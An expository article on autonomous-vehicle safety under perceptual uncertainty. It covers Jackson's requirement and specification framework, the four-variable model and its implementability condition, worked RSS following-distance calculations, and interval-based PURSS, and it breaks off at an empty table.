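# Specifying safety for autonomous vehicles that cannot observe the true state of the road

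## What is the gap between the safety requirement and what the car can check?

A safety requirement for an autonomous vehicle is a statement about the real road that must be true for the vehicle to count as safe. For example, the gap to the car ahead must be long enough to stop in. The vehicle's software cannot check this directly because it has only an estimate of the road, computed from camera, radar and laser measurements. The estimate may be slightly off, omit something that is there, or include something that is not. Showing that the vehicle is safe therefore requires connecting the requirement to a different statement, about the estimate, that the software can evaluate.

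### From the road to the brakes

Descriptions of how a self-driving system works differ more in vocabulary than in substance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides the work into sensing, planning and acting. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides it into perception, planning and control.

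The *true state* is the actual positions, speeds and kinds of everything relevant on the road. Light, radio waves and laser pulses carry some information about it to the car's sensors. Perception software, much of it trained on labelled examples, combines the sensor readings into the *perceived state*, which is the car's estimate of the true state. This estimate typically contains a list of objects, with one entry for each road user (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). The controller (planning and control together) uses the list to choose a manoeuvre and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The car's movement changes the true state, and the cycle repeats.

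| Link in the chain | Example, when following a car | Does the requirement concern it? | Can the controller read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | A car 39 m ahead, doing 20 m/s | Yes | No |
| Sensor readings | Radar echoes, camera pixels | No | Only through perception |
| Perceived state | List entry: car, 42 m, 20 m/s | No | Yes |
| Command | Brake at 4 m/s² | No | Yes |
| Resulting motion | The car slows, depending on tyres and road surface | Yes | Only through sensors |

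No row has a plain "yes" in both columns. Even the car's own speed reaches the controller as a measurement.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Software engineers developed a vocabulary for this problem in the 1990s, for systems such as lifts and turnstiles. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine (the computer and its program) from the environment (the part of the world that the machine is there to affect). A requirement is a condition on the environment, not on the contents of the machine's memory. For example, a lift should come to the floor where people are waiting. The machine interacts with the environment only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both, such as a floor sensor switching on. A specification is a condition on shared phenomena alone, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything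 about lifts.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules that a requirement must obey to count as a specification. The requirement must mention only phenomena that the machine shares with its environment, constrain only phenomena that the machine controls, and state every constraint solely in terms of what has already happened.

Domain knowledge, meaning facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, bridges the distance between the two. The position of Jackson's lift is not a shared phenomenon. The floor sensor, however, is on whenever the lift is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising lift travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the lift a quarter of an inch below the floor, although it never reads the lift's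 position. Jackson writes the general relation as

$$E, S \vdash R$$

where $E$ is the domain knowledge, $S$ the specification and $R$ the requirement. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the environment.

Sometimes no suitable $S$ exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot distinguish between passengers, so no program that relies on its buttons and sensors can meet that requirement.

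For an autonomous vehicle, $S$ has to be a *checkable specification*, a rule stated only in terms of what the vehicle can read or compute. The part of $E$ that deserves suspicion is the set of *environment assumptions*, the statements about the world or the sensors that must be true for the vehicle to meet the requirement by meeting the checkable specification.

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, works through the argument for a handbrake that releases itself:

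- **Requirement:** if the motor is speeding up, the handbrake is released.
- **Specification:** if the variable `motor.Regime` has the value "up", the variable `handBrakeCtrl` has the value "off".
- **Assumptions:** `motor.Regime` is "up" exactly when the motor is speeding up, and `handBrakeCtrl` is "off" exactly when the handbrake is released.

Replacing the variables with the physical facts, as the assumptions permit, turns the specification into the requirement. That requirement serves a higher one, that the handbrake comes off when the driver wants to start, but only if the motor speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator. This assumption is false on a hot summer day, when the air conditioning starts, the motor speeds up, and the handbrake comes off with nobody's foot on the pedal. The program has still met its specification, and the motor sensor has reported correctly. Van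 Lamsweerde's remedies are to exclude the air-conditioning case or to stop inferring the driver's wishes from the motor, for instance by fitting a button.

An Airbus A320 that overran a wet runway at Warsaw may have done so for a similar reason. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) analyse the case in the same form in their university lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*. The aircraft should permit reverse thrust exactly when it is moving on the runway, and the software permitted it exactly when pulses arrived from the wheel sensors. This design relied on two assumptions: that pulses meant the wheels were turning, and that turning wheels meant the aircraft was moving. The first held, but on the wet runway the aircraft was aquaplaning and its wheels were not turning, so the avionics blocked the pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust. An environment assumption can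 thus fail while every sensor works. When the specification and domain knowledge do not together guarantee the requirement, Godfrey and colleagues suggest strengthening the specification, strengthening the domain knowledge or weakening the requirement, though strengthening the domain knowledge helps only if the added statements are true.

Machine learning makes the assumptions harder to write down. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same relation to a simulated braking system that joins a learned pedestrian detector to a conventional braking controller. The researchers used an evolutionary search to vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, looking for scenarios in which the car failed to brake properly. The failures they found included scenarios with small children, pedestrians crossing from left to right,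 and bad weather. An engineer might well list "the pedestrian is visible" as an assumption, but hardly anyone would think to list "the pedestrian crosses from the right". Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog differently, as a sign that the developers had not properly stated the conditions in which the system should work. They do not claim to find every failure, since the search covers only the factors that someone has put into it.

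### The following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a published set of formal driving rules, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced. It starts from five common-sense principles, and the first is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars driving in the same direction in one lane, they turn that principle into a minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car:

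$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \rho\cdot\frac{v_r + u}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, here the autonomous one.
- $v_f$ is the speed of the front car.
- $\rho$ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- $a$ is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that delay, and $u$ is the speed it has then reached by the end of it.
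- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for, while the rear car speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes as gently as the rule permits. Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or once the rear car has stopped. If the distance is sufficient at both moments, it is sufficient throughout.

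Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. Before braking, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs up to 21²/8 = 55.125 m to stop, while the front car can stop in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum distance between them is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes the same acceleration and braking values with a response time of 0.3 s, which would reduce the distance to 34.1 m.

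(The full rules have a sideways distance as well. A situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) sets out.)

The formula assumes something about the environment: that the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$, which is 8 m/s² in the example. The rear car cannot check this, and if the front car brakes harder, the proof of safety no longer applies. A higher value for $b_f$ is safer but makes the driving overly cautious. In the limit, the rule treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would require a gap of 65.4 m in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value.

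The other assumption is easier to miss. Hasuo describes an RSS condition as "instantly checkable", in the sense that it mentions only current quantities and no future ones. That satisfies Jackson and Zave's rule about the future, and it is a real achievement, since it replaces a question about the next several seconds with a question about now. But the formula still breaks their rule about shared phenomena. Its inputs are the true speeds, and the distance to compare with the result is the true distance. The vehicle can evaluate only a copy of the rule with perceived values in it:

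$$\text{requirement: } d > d_{\min}(v_r, v_f) \qquad\qquad \text{check: } \hat{d} > d_{\min}(\hat{v}_r, \hat{v}_f)$$

Here $d$ is the true gap and the hats mark perceived values. The check guarantees the requirement if the perceived values equal the true ones or err only in the safe direction. When designing the driving policy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly assume a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully, and they leave sensing errors for later in the paper.

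### What can be wrong with the perceived state

Czarnecki and Salay call the vehicle's limited knowledge of the true state *perceptual uncertainty*. They borrow the idea from measurement engineering, which largely stopped expressing accuracy as a number because calculating it requires the true value, which nobody knows. Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainty into three kinds, each of which can make the distance check produce the wrong result.

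*Physical state uncertainty* concerns where an object is and how fast it is moving. An error of one metre in the gap shifts the comparison by one metre. Errors in speed matter more, and their effect depends on their direction. If the lead car is travelling at 15 m/s but the car behind perceives its speed as 20 m/s, the check requires only 40.4 m when the safe distance is 51.3 m. A gap of 45 m then passes, although it is over six metres too short. If the car behind underestimated the lead car's speed instead, the check would require a larger gap than necessary.

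*Classification uncertainty* concerns what an object is. In an example from Hoss and colleagues, the system takes a pedestrian for a cyclist. Such errors affect the distance check when the rule depends on the type of road user, as it does in RSS, which gives pedestrians their own parameters and possible paths. Suppose a version of the rule assumed that cars could brake at up to 8 m/s² but heavy lorries at only 6 m/s². If perception labelled a car as a lorry, the rule would set the minimum distance at 32.0 m instead of the necessary 40.4 m, even if every position and speed were correct.

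*Existence uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether an object is there at all. If perception misses the lead car, the list has no entry for it, so the controller has no distance to compare and the check passes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the same point about RSS, noting that if perception does not detect the vehicle in front, there is no guarantee that the car will obey the rule against hitting it. The opposite error is a ghost object, an entry for something that is not on the road. Testers call missed objects false negatives and ghosts false positives.

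Missed detections and false detections can both last for many frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, in which perception missed a lead vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames and a false detection lasted for 24. Even a serious perception error can leave the car a safe way to avoid a collision. The braking needed to avoid the missed vehicle reached the metric's ceiling of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change, with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², would have been enough. This single scene shows that such errors happen and can persist, but not how often.

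### Two ways to be wrong

With both cars at 20 m/s, and perception correct about everything except a 3 m error in the gap, the check and the requirement can combine in four ways:

| | Requirement holds (true gap above 40.4 m) | Requirement fails (true gap below 40.4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | Perceived 45 m, true 42 m: the car rightly carries on | Perceived 42 m, true 39 m: the car carries on too close |
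| **Check fails** | Perceived 39 m, true 42 m: the car brakes for no reason | Perceived 36 m, true 39 m: the car rightly brakes |

The dangerous case is when the check passes but the requirement fails, and it usually goes unnoticed. At a true gap of 39 m, the cars will collide only if the lead car brakes very hard and the rear car responds about as badly as the rule permits. The car can therefore drive like this for a long time without a collision, and nothing in the perceived state will show that the requirement is violated.

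A check that fails while the requirement holds reduces *availability*, which is how often the vehicle carries out a useful action when that action is in fact safe. The relation $E, S \vdash R$ does not prevent this, because it means only that the requirement must hold whenever the assumptions and the specification do. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore ask separately that a driving rule be useful, meaning that it does not make the car so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Reducing one of the two errors also tends to increase the other. Requiring a perceived gap of 43.4 m instead of 40.4 m, a simple margin for sensor error, would catch the dangerous case in the table, but it would also make the car brake at a true gap of 42 m that perception had measured perfectly.

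## When can a controller meet a requirement about things it cannot observe?

A margin for sensor error works in the car-following example because one action suits every true gap that the reading allows. If perception reports 42 m and may be wrong by 3 m, the true gap is between 39 m and 45 m. Braking is safe throughout that range, although it is sometimes unnecessary. But if two true states produce the same reading and require opposite actions, no program can meet the requirement, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two states.

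### The four-variable model

Engineers can check for this problem before anyone writes the software, using a description of control systems that Parnas and Madey called the *four-variable model*. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, trace its use back to 1978 and the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. Engineers also used it in the 1990s to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Ontario. The four variables are:

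- **Monitored variables:** the physical quantities that the system should respond to, such as the true positions and speeds of other road users.
- **Input variables:** the values that the software reads.
- **Output variables:** the values that the software sets, such as a braking command.
- **Controlled variables:** the physical quantities that the system affects, such as the car's actual deceleration.

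Five relations connect them:

| Relation | From | To | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT (nature) | Monitored | Controlled | What physics permits |
| REQ | Monitored | Controlled | What the system should do |
| IN | Monitored | Input | What the sensors may report in each true state |
| SOF | Input | Output | What the software does |
| OUT | Output | Controlled | What the actuators may do in response to each command |

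In Jackson's terms, REQ is the requirement, while NAT, IN and OUT are domain knowledge. They are relations rather than functions, so IN can link one true state to several readings. It can also link several true states to one reading.

For an autonomous vehicle, an engineer must decide whether perception belongs to IN or to SOF. If IN ends at the sensors, SOF receives raw data, and a proof that no suitable SOF exists means no perception software could help. If IN includes perception, SOF receives the perceived state, and better perception software might still solve the problem despite such a proof.

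### One reading, several true states

Parnas and Madey counted software as acceptable if

$$\text{NAT} \cap (\text{IN} ; \text{SOF} ; \text{OUT}) \subseteq \text{REQ}$$

where the semicolons mean that each relation feeds the next. In words, whenever the system responds in a physically possible way, the requirement must allow that response. Patcas and colleagues show that this condition is too weak. It accepts software that demands something physically impossible, because the intersection with NAT removes the impossible response before the comparison. It also accepts a system that does not respond at all in some true states, since there is then no response to compare.

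A third flaw is that the original condition misses failures that happen only some of the time, because it covers only the chains that reach an output. In an example from Patcas and colleagues, a converter turns voltages between 0 and 5 V into whole numbers, and a program doubles the number and stores the result in eight bits, which can hold nothing above 255. The converter is accurate to ±0.02 V, so a true voltage of 2.49 V may give a reading of 126, 127 or 128. The program fails on 128, because doubling it gives 256. They call the original condition "angelic" because it relies on luck at every step. Their own "demonic" condition rejects a design if even one possible outcome is bad.

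They then prove exactly when acceptable software exists, assuming that the requirement asks only for physically possible responses. Both of these must hold:

1. The sensors produce some reading in every true state that the requirement covers.
2. For every reading that can occur in those states, there is a command whose every possible physical result is acceptable in every true state that could have produced the reading.

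The second condition is the important one for driving. Let $U(i)$ be the *uncertainty set*, the set of all true states that could have produced reading $i$. Let $A(m)$ be the *safe action set*, which contains the actions that satisfy the requirement in true state $m$. For every reading $i$ there must be a command $o$ such that

$$\text{OUT}(o) \subseteq \bigcap_{m \in U(i)} A(m)$$

It is not enough for each true state to have a safe action. One action has to be safe in all of them.

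The voltage converter shows how this can fail. The reading 127 may mean 2.47, 2.49 or 2.51 V. If the requirement prescribes a different exact output for each of these voltages, whatever the software does on reading 127 will be wrong for at least two of them. The usual engineering remedy is to give the requirement a tolerance. Suppose the output should be double the voltage, which makes the exact values 4.94, 4.98 and 5.02 V. With a tolerance of ±0.03 V, the allowed ranges for the lowest and highest voltages do not overlap, so there is still no solution. With ±0.04 V, a single output, 4.98 V, is acceptable for all three. (The reading can in fact come from any voltage between about 2.46 and 2.52 V, and covering that whole range takes about ±0.06 V.)

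Patcas and colleagues use the condition to repair the requirement for a nuclear reactor's pressure trip, which commands a shutdown when the pressure is too high. The system should trip at 2450 units or more and not trip at 2400 or less. In between, it should leave its output unchanged, so that sensor noise does not make it switch back and forth. The converter rounds down and can be off by 5 units, so a reading of 2395 may come from any pressure from 2390 to just under 2401. If the system has already tripped, it should cancel the trip at 2400 but keep it at 2400.5. Both pressures can produce a reading of 2395, so no single output meets the requirement in both cases. The same conflict arises for every reading from 2395 to 2405 after a trip, and for every reading from 2445 to 2454 before one.

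Patcas and colleagues accept either output in two narrow bands, one just below 2400 and one just above 2450. The program then trips at a reading of 2455 or more, cancels the trip below 2395, and otherwise changes nothing. As a result, the reactor may keep running at a true pressure of almost 2460. Placing the upper band below 2450 would have been equally valid under the theorem, but then the reactor might trip unnecessarily from 2440 upwards. Because the choice trades some safety against some availability, Patcas and colleagues want domain experts and the client to approve the new tolerances.

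### The undetected pedestrian

The same thing happens at a pedestrian crossing. Suppose the car must stop if anyone is on the crossing and drive through without stopping if nobody is. Perception usually detects pedestrians but occasionally misses one for the whole approach.

| True state | Reading | What the requirement allows |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing empty | Nobody detected | Drive through |
| Pedestrian detected | Pedestrian | Stop |
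| Pedestrian missed | Nobody detected | Stop |

The first and last rows have the same reading, but no single action meets the requirement in both, so no software can meet it with this perception system. Showing that the last row is rare would not change this result, because the condition does not depend on probability.

Without the instruction to drive through an empty crossing, the car could meet the requirement trivially by stopping every time. The demonic condition does not exclude this solution, because stopping counts as a response. An imperfect sensor can make it impossible to satisfy both instructions together.

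### What memory adds

A car can base its decisions on earlier readings as well as the latest one. The relations in the theorem have no internal state, but Patcas and colleagues note that engineers can add time by treating each variable as a function of time. The test stays the same, except that a sequence of readings replaces the single reading. Memory can shrink the uncertainty set but never enlarge it, because a true state must also be compatible with the earlier readings.

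Suppose the car detected a pedestrian in the middle of an 8 m wide crossing one second ago and now detects nobody. If pedestrians walk no faster than 2 m/s, this one cannot have covered the 4 m to the kerb, so the car must stop. A controller without memory could not distinguish this situation from an empty crossing. The conclusion depends on an environment assumption about walking speed, which a running child would violate.

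Memory does not help if perception has missed the pedestrian from the start, because the entire sequence of readings is then the same as for an empty crossing. Whether a long run of empty readings proves anything depends on what else is known. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes four computers in a row, each holding a number, the first of which has to print the largest. At time 1 it receives a message that its neighbour holds 100. If messages take one time step and every computer promptly passes on any larger number, a larger number would arrive by time 3, so if none does, 100 must be the maximum. But if there might be a fifth computer further along, the absence of a larger number by time 3 does not prove that 100 is the maximum.

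The car can conclude from a run of empty readings that the crossing is empty only if its perception can never miss a pedestrian for that long. This limit on how long a miss can last is an assumption, and it can be wrong. In the nuScenes scene where perception missed the lead vehicle, the miss lasted 38 frames, so an assumed limit of 20 frames would have been false.

### Acting only on what is known

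Moses calls the general result behind these examples the *Knowledge of Preconditions* principle. If a fact must be true whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must also know that fact whenever it performs the action. In symbols, where $K_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ knows the fact $\varphi$:

$$\text{if } \varphi \text{ is necessary for } \text{does}_i(\alpha), \text{ then } K_i\varphi \text{ is necessary for } \text{does}_i(\alpha)$$

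"Know" is a technical term here and doesn't imply thinking. An agent's *local state* is the information it can use to choose its actions, such as the contents of its memory. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where the agent has that same local state. Moses applies the definition even to a lamp switch. A switch in the "on" position knows that the lamp is shining if and only if bulbs can never burn out and the wiring always works.

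The principle has two conditions:

- The fact must be a *necessary condition*, meaning that it holds in every possible situation in which the agent acts. A fact that merely holds most of the time does not qualify.
- The action must be *conscious*, which means only that the agent's local state completely determines whether it performs the action.

To prove this, suppose an agent acts without knowing $\varphi$. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation with the same local state in which $\varphi$ is false. Because the local state determines the action, the agent acts in that situation too, so $\varphi$ is not a necessary condition for the action.

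Moses illustrates the principle with a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses to pay her. The bank's rule mentions only the balance, not what the machine knows about it. Yet a machine that paid without knowing the balance would, in some other possible situation, pay a customer who had no money. The machine therefore has to refuse Alice to comply with the rule, which reduces its availability.

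To obey the rule "proceed only if the crossing is empty", a car whose software always responds in the same way to the same data and memory must proceed only when that information rules out anyone being on the crossing. If perception can miss a pedestrian for the whole approach, a reading of "nobody detected" never rules this out, so the car must either stop every time or sometimes break the rule. A runtime monitor that reads the same sensors cannot change this, because its output does not help distinguish an empty crossing from one with a missed pedestrian.

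The formal theorem does not cover nondeterministic programs or asynchronous systems (where an agent cannot count on being able to act at any given moment), but Moses notes that variants of it do. Acting at random would not help a car meet a requirement about things it cannot observe, because a car that tossed a coin before proceeding would still sometimes proceed with a pedestrian in front of it.

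Knowledge in this sense cannot be false, since the actual situation is always among those that share the agent's local state. But when a detector reports an empty crossing and the planner ignores the possibility of a pedestrian, the car is acting on a belief, which may be false. An engineer can make this belief count as knowledge in the model by leaving out missed pedestrians, just as one could leave out burnt-out bulbs. The proof would then hold for the model, but not for a road where the detector does miss someone.

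### Reasoning with beliefs that may be false

*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives a formal account of vehicles that act on such beliefs ("doxastic" means relating to belief). A vehicle's belief is a set of *alternative realities*, each a small model of the world with a possible past, present and future. The set assigns no probabilities to them and need not contain the true state. The term "belief set" distinguishes it from a belief in robotics, which is usually a probability distribution over possible true states.

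A *belief formation function* determines the belief set from the observations so far and the current knowledge base, which contains information that engineers built in or trusted sources supplied. Belief formation is *knowledge-consistent* if every belief set agrees with the knowledge base at that time. The beliefs may still be false, because the knowledge base may contain mistakes. In the later report *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) remarks that "hard beliefs" would be a better term than "knowledge", because the vehicle has no access to the truth.

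Rakow's running example is an autonomous car that wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, with avoiding a collision as the higher priority. If the oncoming car is fast, it will be out of the way in time. If it is slow, turning causes a crash. The autonomous car cannot observe the other car's type or position, only its colour, and its knowledge base says that red cars are fast and blue cars slow. Small changes to the example lead to very different results:

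- **The sensor swaps the two colours at a distance.** The car at first believes that a slow car is fast, or the reverse. But it has to move one step forward in either case, and by then it is close enough to see the right colour. It corrects its belief before it has to decide whether to turn.
- **The sensor always swaps the colours.** The car believes that a slow oncoming car is fast, so turning looks safe when it is not. An engineer who knows about the fault can program the car to turn when it believes the other car is slow. This works, but it contradicts the car's own predictions. Rakow calls such a system automatic and not autonomous.
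- **The car is unsure of its own starting position.** In one alternative reality it has reached the junction and should turn, and in the other it should drive on. No single action is best in both, so the car cannot decide from its beliefs.

The last case applies the same condition from Patcas and colleagues to the situations the car considers possible, rather than those that are actually possible. A car can meet this condition and still crash if the true situation is not among those it considers possible. Rakow therefore also compares the car's behaviour with what happens in a separate model of the actual world.

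Rakow proves that, for finite models, an algorithm can decide whether any knowledge-consistent way of forming beliefs would let the vehicle achieve its goals, and can construct one if it exists. The method synthesises strategies from goals written in temporal logic, a task whose worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially. Rakow intends it for simple, abstract models early in design. The "actual world" in the proof is the designers' model, and Rakow leaves the difference between that model and the real road to later design steps.

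### Which facts matter

A vehicle does not need to resolve every uncertainty, and which ones matter depends on its goals. It must slow down for people who want to cross, whatever colour their shirts are, and Rakow suggests that an engineer might tolerate a system that mistakes a giant flower pot for a litter bin. The number of pedestrians does not affect whether the car should slow down, but it does affect how long the crossing will stay occupied, so it becomes relevant if the car must also minimise travel time and could take a detour.

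Rakow calls a combination of built-in knowledge, observations and possible beliefs relevant if it lets the vehicle do as well as it could with direct access to the true state of the model, and if removing anything from it would make the vehicle do worse. There may be several such combinations, because one element can replace another. In Rakow's example, a car has to work out its average acceleration and can observe its position, its speed and the time. Rain spoils the position measurement, so the car needs speed and time. If it has the built-in knowledge that it will not rain, position and time are enough. The assumption then replaces the speed sensor, but the calculation will be wrong if it rains.

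Rakow builds on *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, in which Damm and Finkbeiner ask whether observing more of the world improves control enough to justify the cost. The perimeter is the boundary between what the model includes and what it leaves out. Often no strategy can guarantee every objective, however much the system observes. For example, a car cannot rule out a collision if another driver is determined to hit it. If only guaranteed success counted, all strategies would be equally bad and extra sensors would appear worthless. Damm and Finkbeiner therefore prefer one strategy to another if it does better in comparable situations, which they call *remorsefree dominance*. Braking before an unavoidable crash can then count as better than not braking, and a sensor that makes the braking possible can count as an improvement.

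### Ways out

When no single action fits a belief set, Rakow suggests adding sensors, adding knowledge, or weakening the goals, for instance to "if you are uncertain, choose the safe option". Another possibility is to look for an action that nobody had considered. At the crossing, the options look like this:

| Way out | Effect on the condition | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | Fewer true states share a reading | Add a thermal camera | Money, and some pedestrians may still go undetected |
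| Stronger assumption | The analysis excludes some true states | Assume that perception detects everyone within 15 m | No guarantee when the assumption is false |
| Weaker requirement | More actions are acceptable | Limit the probability of hitting someone instead of forbidding it | Some collisions become acceptable |
| Different action | One action may suit all the true states | Approach slowly | Time |

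Better sensors and stronger assumptions have the same mathematical effect of shrinking the uncertainty set, but only better sensors change what the car can distinguish. Assumptions need their own evidence, because a designer can use unsupported ones to make almost any requirement look achievable.

Weakening a requirement helps only if it removes the part the controller cannot meet. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Arnsberger et al., 2016) uses *passive safety*, which requires only that no collision occurs while the system itself is moving. A controller cannot guarantee that nobody will drive into its car while it is stationary, and passive safety does not require it to. But passive safety still forbids hitting a pedestrian the car has not detected, because the car would be moving.

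The different action often needs a new assumption as well. Suppose perception may miss a pedestrian at long range but always detects one within 15 m. A car that takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance if it is travelling at about 33 km/h, but it needs 31 m at 50 km/h. Approaching at 33 km/h is therefore acceptable whether or not the crossing is empty, as long as the 15 m assumption holds. Algorithms can find some solutions of this kind by tightening a rule until it covers every true state in the uncertainty set.

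The car must also be able to carry out the action. In *A Separation Principle for Embedded System Interfacing*, Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum ask whether one team can choose the sensors and another the actuators independently. They can if every relation in the model is a function, so that each true state has exactly one reading and one acceptable response. If the hardware is inaccurate or the requirement allows tolerances, checking the sensors and actuators separately is not enough in general. Suppose a car can only continue at 50 km/h or stop. Its sensors cannot distinguish an empty crossing from an occupied one, but they pass their check because approaching slowly would be acceptable at both. The actuators also pass their check, because the car can drive through an empty crossing and stop at an occupied one. But the car cannot approach slowly, so no software can make it meet the requirement.

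## Can a safety rule be tightened to cover every possible sensor error?

If engineers know how wrong the perceived state can be, they can often repair a rule that assumes perfect perception. The repaired rule permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the uncertainty set. This turns the implementability condition from the four-variable model into a procedure for choosing actions. The original safety proof still applies because the true state is among the states the rule covers. But this works only if the uncertainty set contains the true state, and the car can do something useful only if the repaired rule still permits some action.

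### A longer following distance

Suppose both cars appear to be travelling at 20 m/s, but the perceived gap may be wrong by up to 2 m and the perceived speed of the lead car by up to 1 m/s. Many true states lie within these limits, but the car needs to check only the worst one, in which the gap is smaller than it appears and the lead car slower. A lead car doing 19 m/s can stop in 19²/16 = 22.6 m instead of 25 m, which raises the RSS minimum from 40.4 m to 42.8 m. Since the true gap may be 2 m shorter than the perceived one, the check becomes

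$$\hat{d} - 2 > d_{\min}(20, 19) \approx 42.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{d} > 44.8 \text{ m}$$

If the car's own speed could also be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the perceived gap would have to exceed 47.7 m.

The extra distance reduces availability, most of all when both sensor errors are in the harmless direction. The true gap may then be almost 46.8 m while the lead car is travelling at 21 m/s. The required gap at that speed is only 37.8 m, so the autonomous car brakes with almost 9 m to spare.

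Margins grow much larger when the road surface is uncertain too. Suppose the speeds are known exactly, but the rule must allow for ice on which the rear car can brake at only 1 m/s². The minimum distance is about 206 m if the lead car might still brake at 8 m/s², but about 31 m if the ice limits both cars to 1 m/s². Taking the worst value of each quantity separately therefore covers some unlikely combinations, although the lead car could brake harder if it had better tyres or had just reached a dry patch. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) concludes that a single worst-case distance for all conditions is unlikely to result in a vehicle that people want to use.

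Some researchers therefore vary the margin. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to assess how risky a scenario is for perception, and they use its output to select the RSS parameters. They report smaller safety margins and denser traffic within the same risk limits. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adds a term to the RSS distance:

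$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1 - o)^{\alpha}$$

Here $v$ is the car's own speed, $o$ is a score for how well it can see ahead, and $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The term is zero when visibility is ideal ($o = 1$). With illustrative values of $d_0$ = 2 m, $\tau$ = 0.5 s and $\alpha$ = 1, a score of 0.8 at 20 m/s adds 2.4 m, and a score of 0.5 adds 6 m. Keeping a longer distance in fog is sensible, but we can't know that it covers every possible error unless someone shows that the errors at each score stay below the added distance. The score is also an estimate and may be wrong.

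Tightening a formula does not correct mistakes in the formula itself. The RSS formula relies on the rear car braking less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues found that it can fail when the rear car brakes harder, because the cars may collide partway through braking. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. The minimum is really about 1.9 m, because the gap shrinks by 0.75 m during the rear car's response time and by another 1.1 m before the rear car slows to the front car's speed.

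### Intervals and broader classes

Extra distance alone cannot express doubt about what an object is. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *PURSS*, propose a version of RSS that takes perceptual uncertainty into account. Czarnecki (2019), in the slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, explains the approach. Ordinary RSS uses a *precise world model*, which has one value for each property of each object. PURSS replaces it with an *imprecise world model*, which represents all the states that are credible at a chosen level of confidence. Czarnecki calls the conversion "lifting":

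| Property | Precise model | Imprecise model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 42 m | 40 to 44 m |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 19 to 21 m/s |
| Activity of a pedestrian | Standing | Standing or walking |
| Class of object | Vehicle | Any obstruction in the lane |

Quantities calculated from these values are also intervals. With the speeds in the table, the RSS minimum gap is between 37.8 m and 42.8 m. An action is safe in the imprecise model only if it is safe in every precise model that the imprecise model covers, so a gap of 40 to 44 m fails the check.

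Replacing a class with a broader one has a similar effect. Czarnecki divides lane obstructions into static objects and vehicles ahead. If perception can tell only that something is in the lane, the car must allow for a stationary object, which requires a distance of 65.4 m at 20 m/s. But confusing two cases does not affect safety if the same actions are safe in both, as can happen when perception reports that a pedestrian is standing when they are walking very slowly.

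The level of confidence depends on what is at stake. Czarnecki illustrates this with two proposed requirements:

| What perception must determine | Required accuracy | Allowed chance of error | Share of driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
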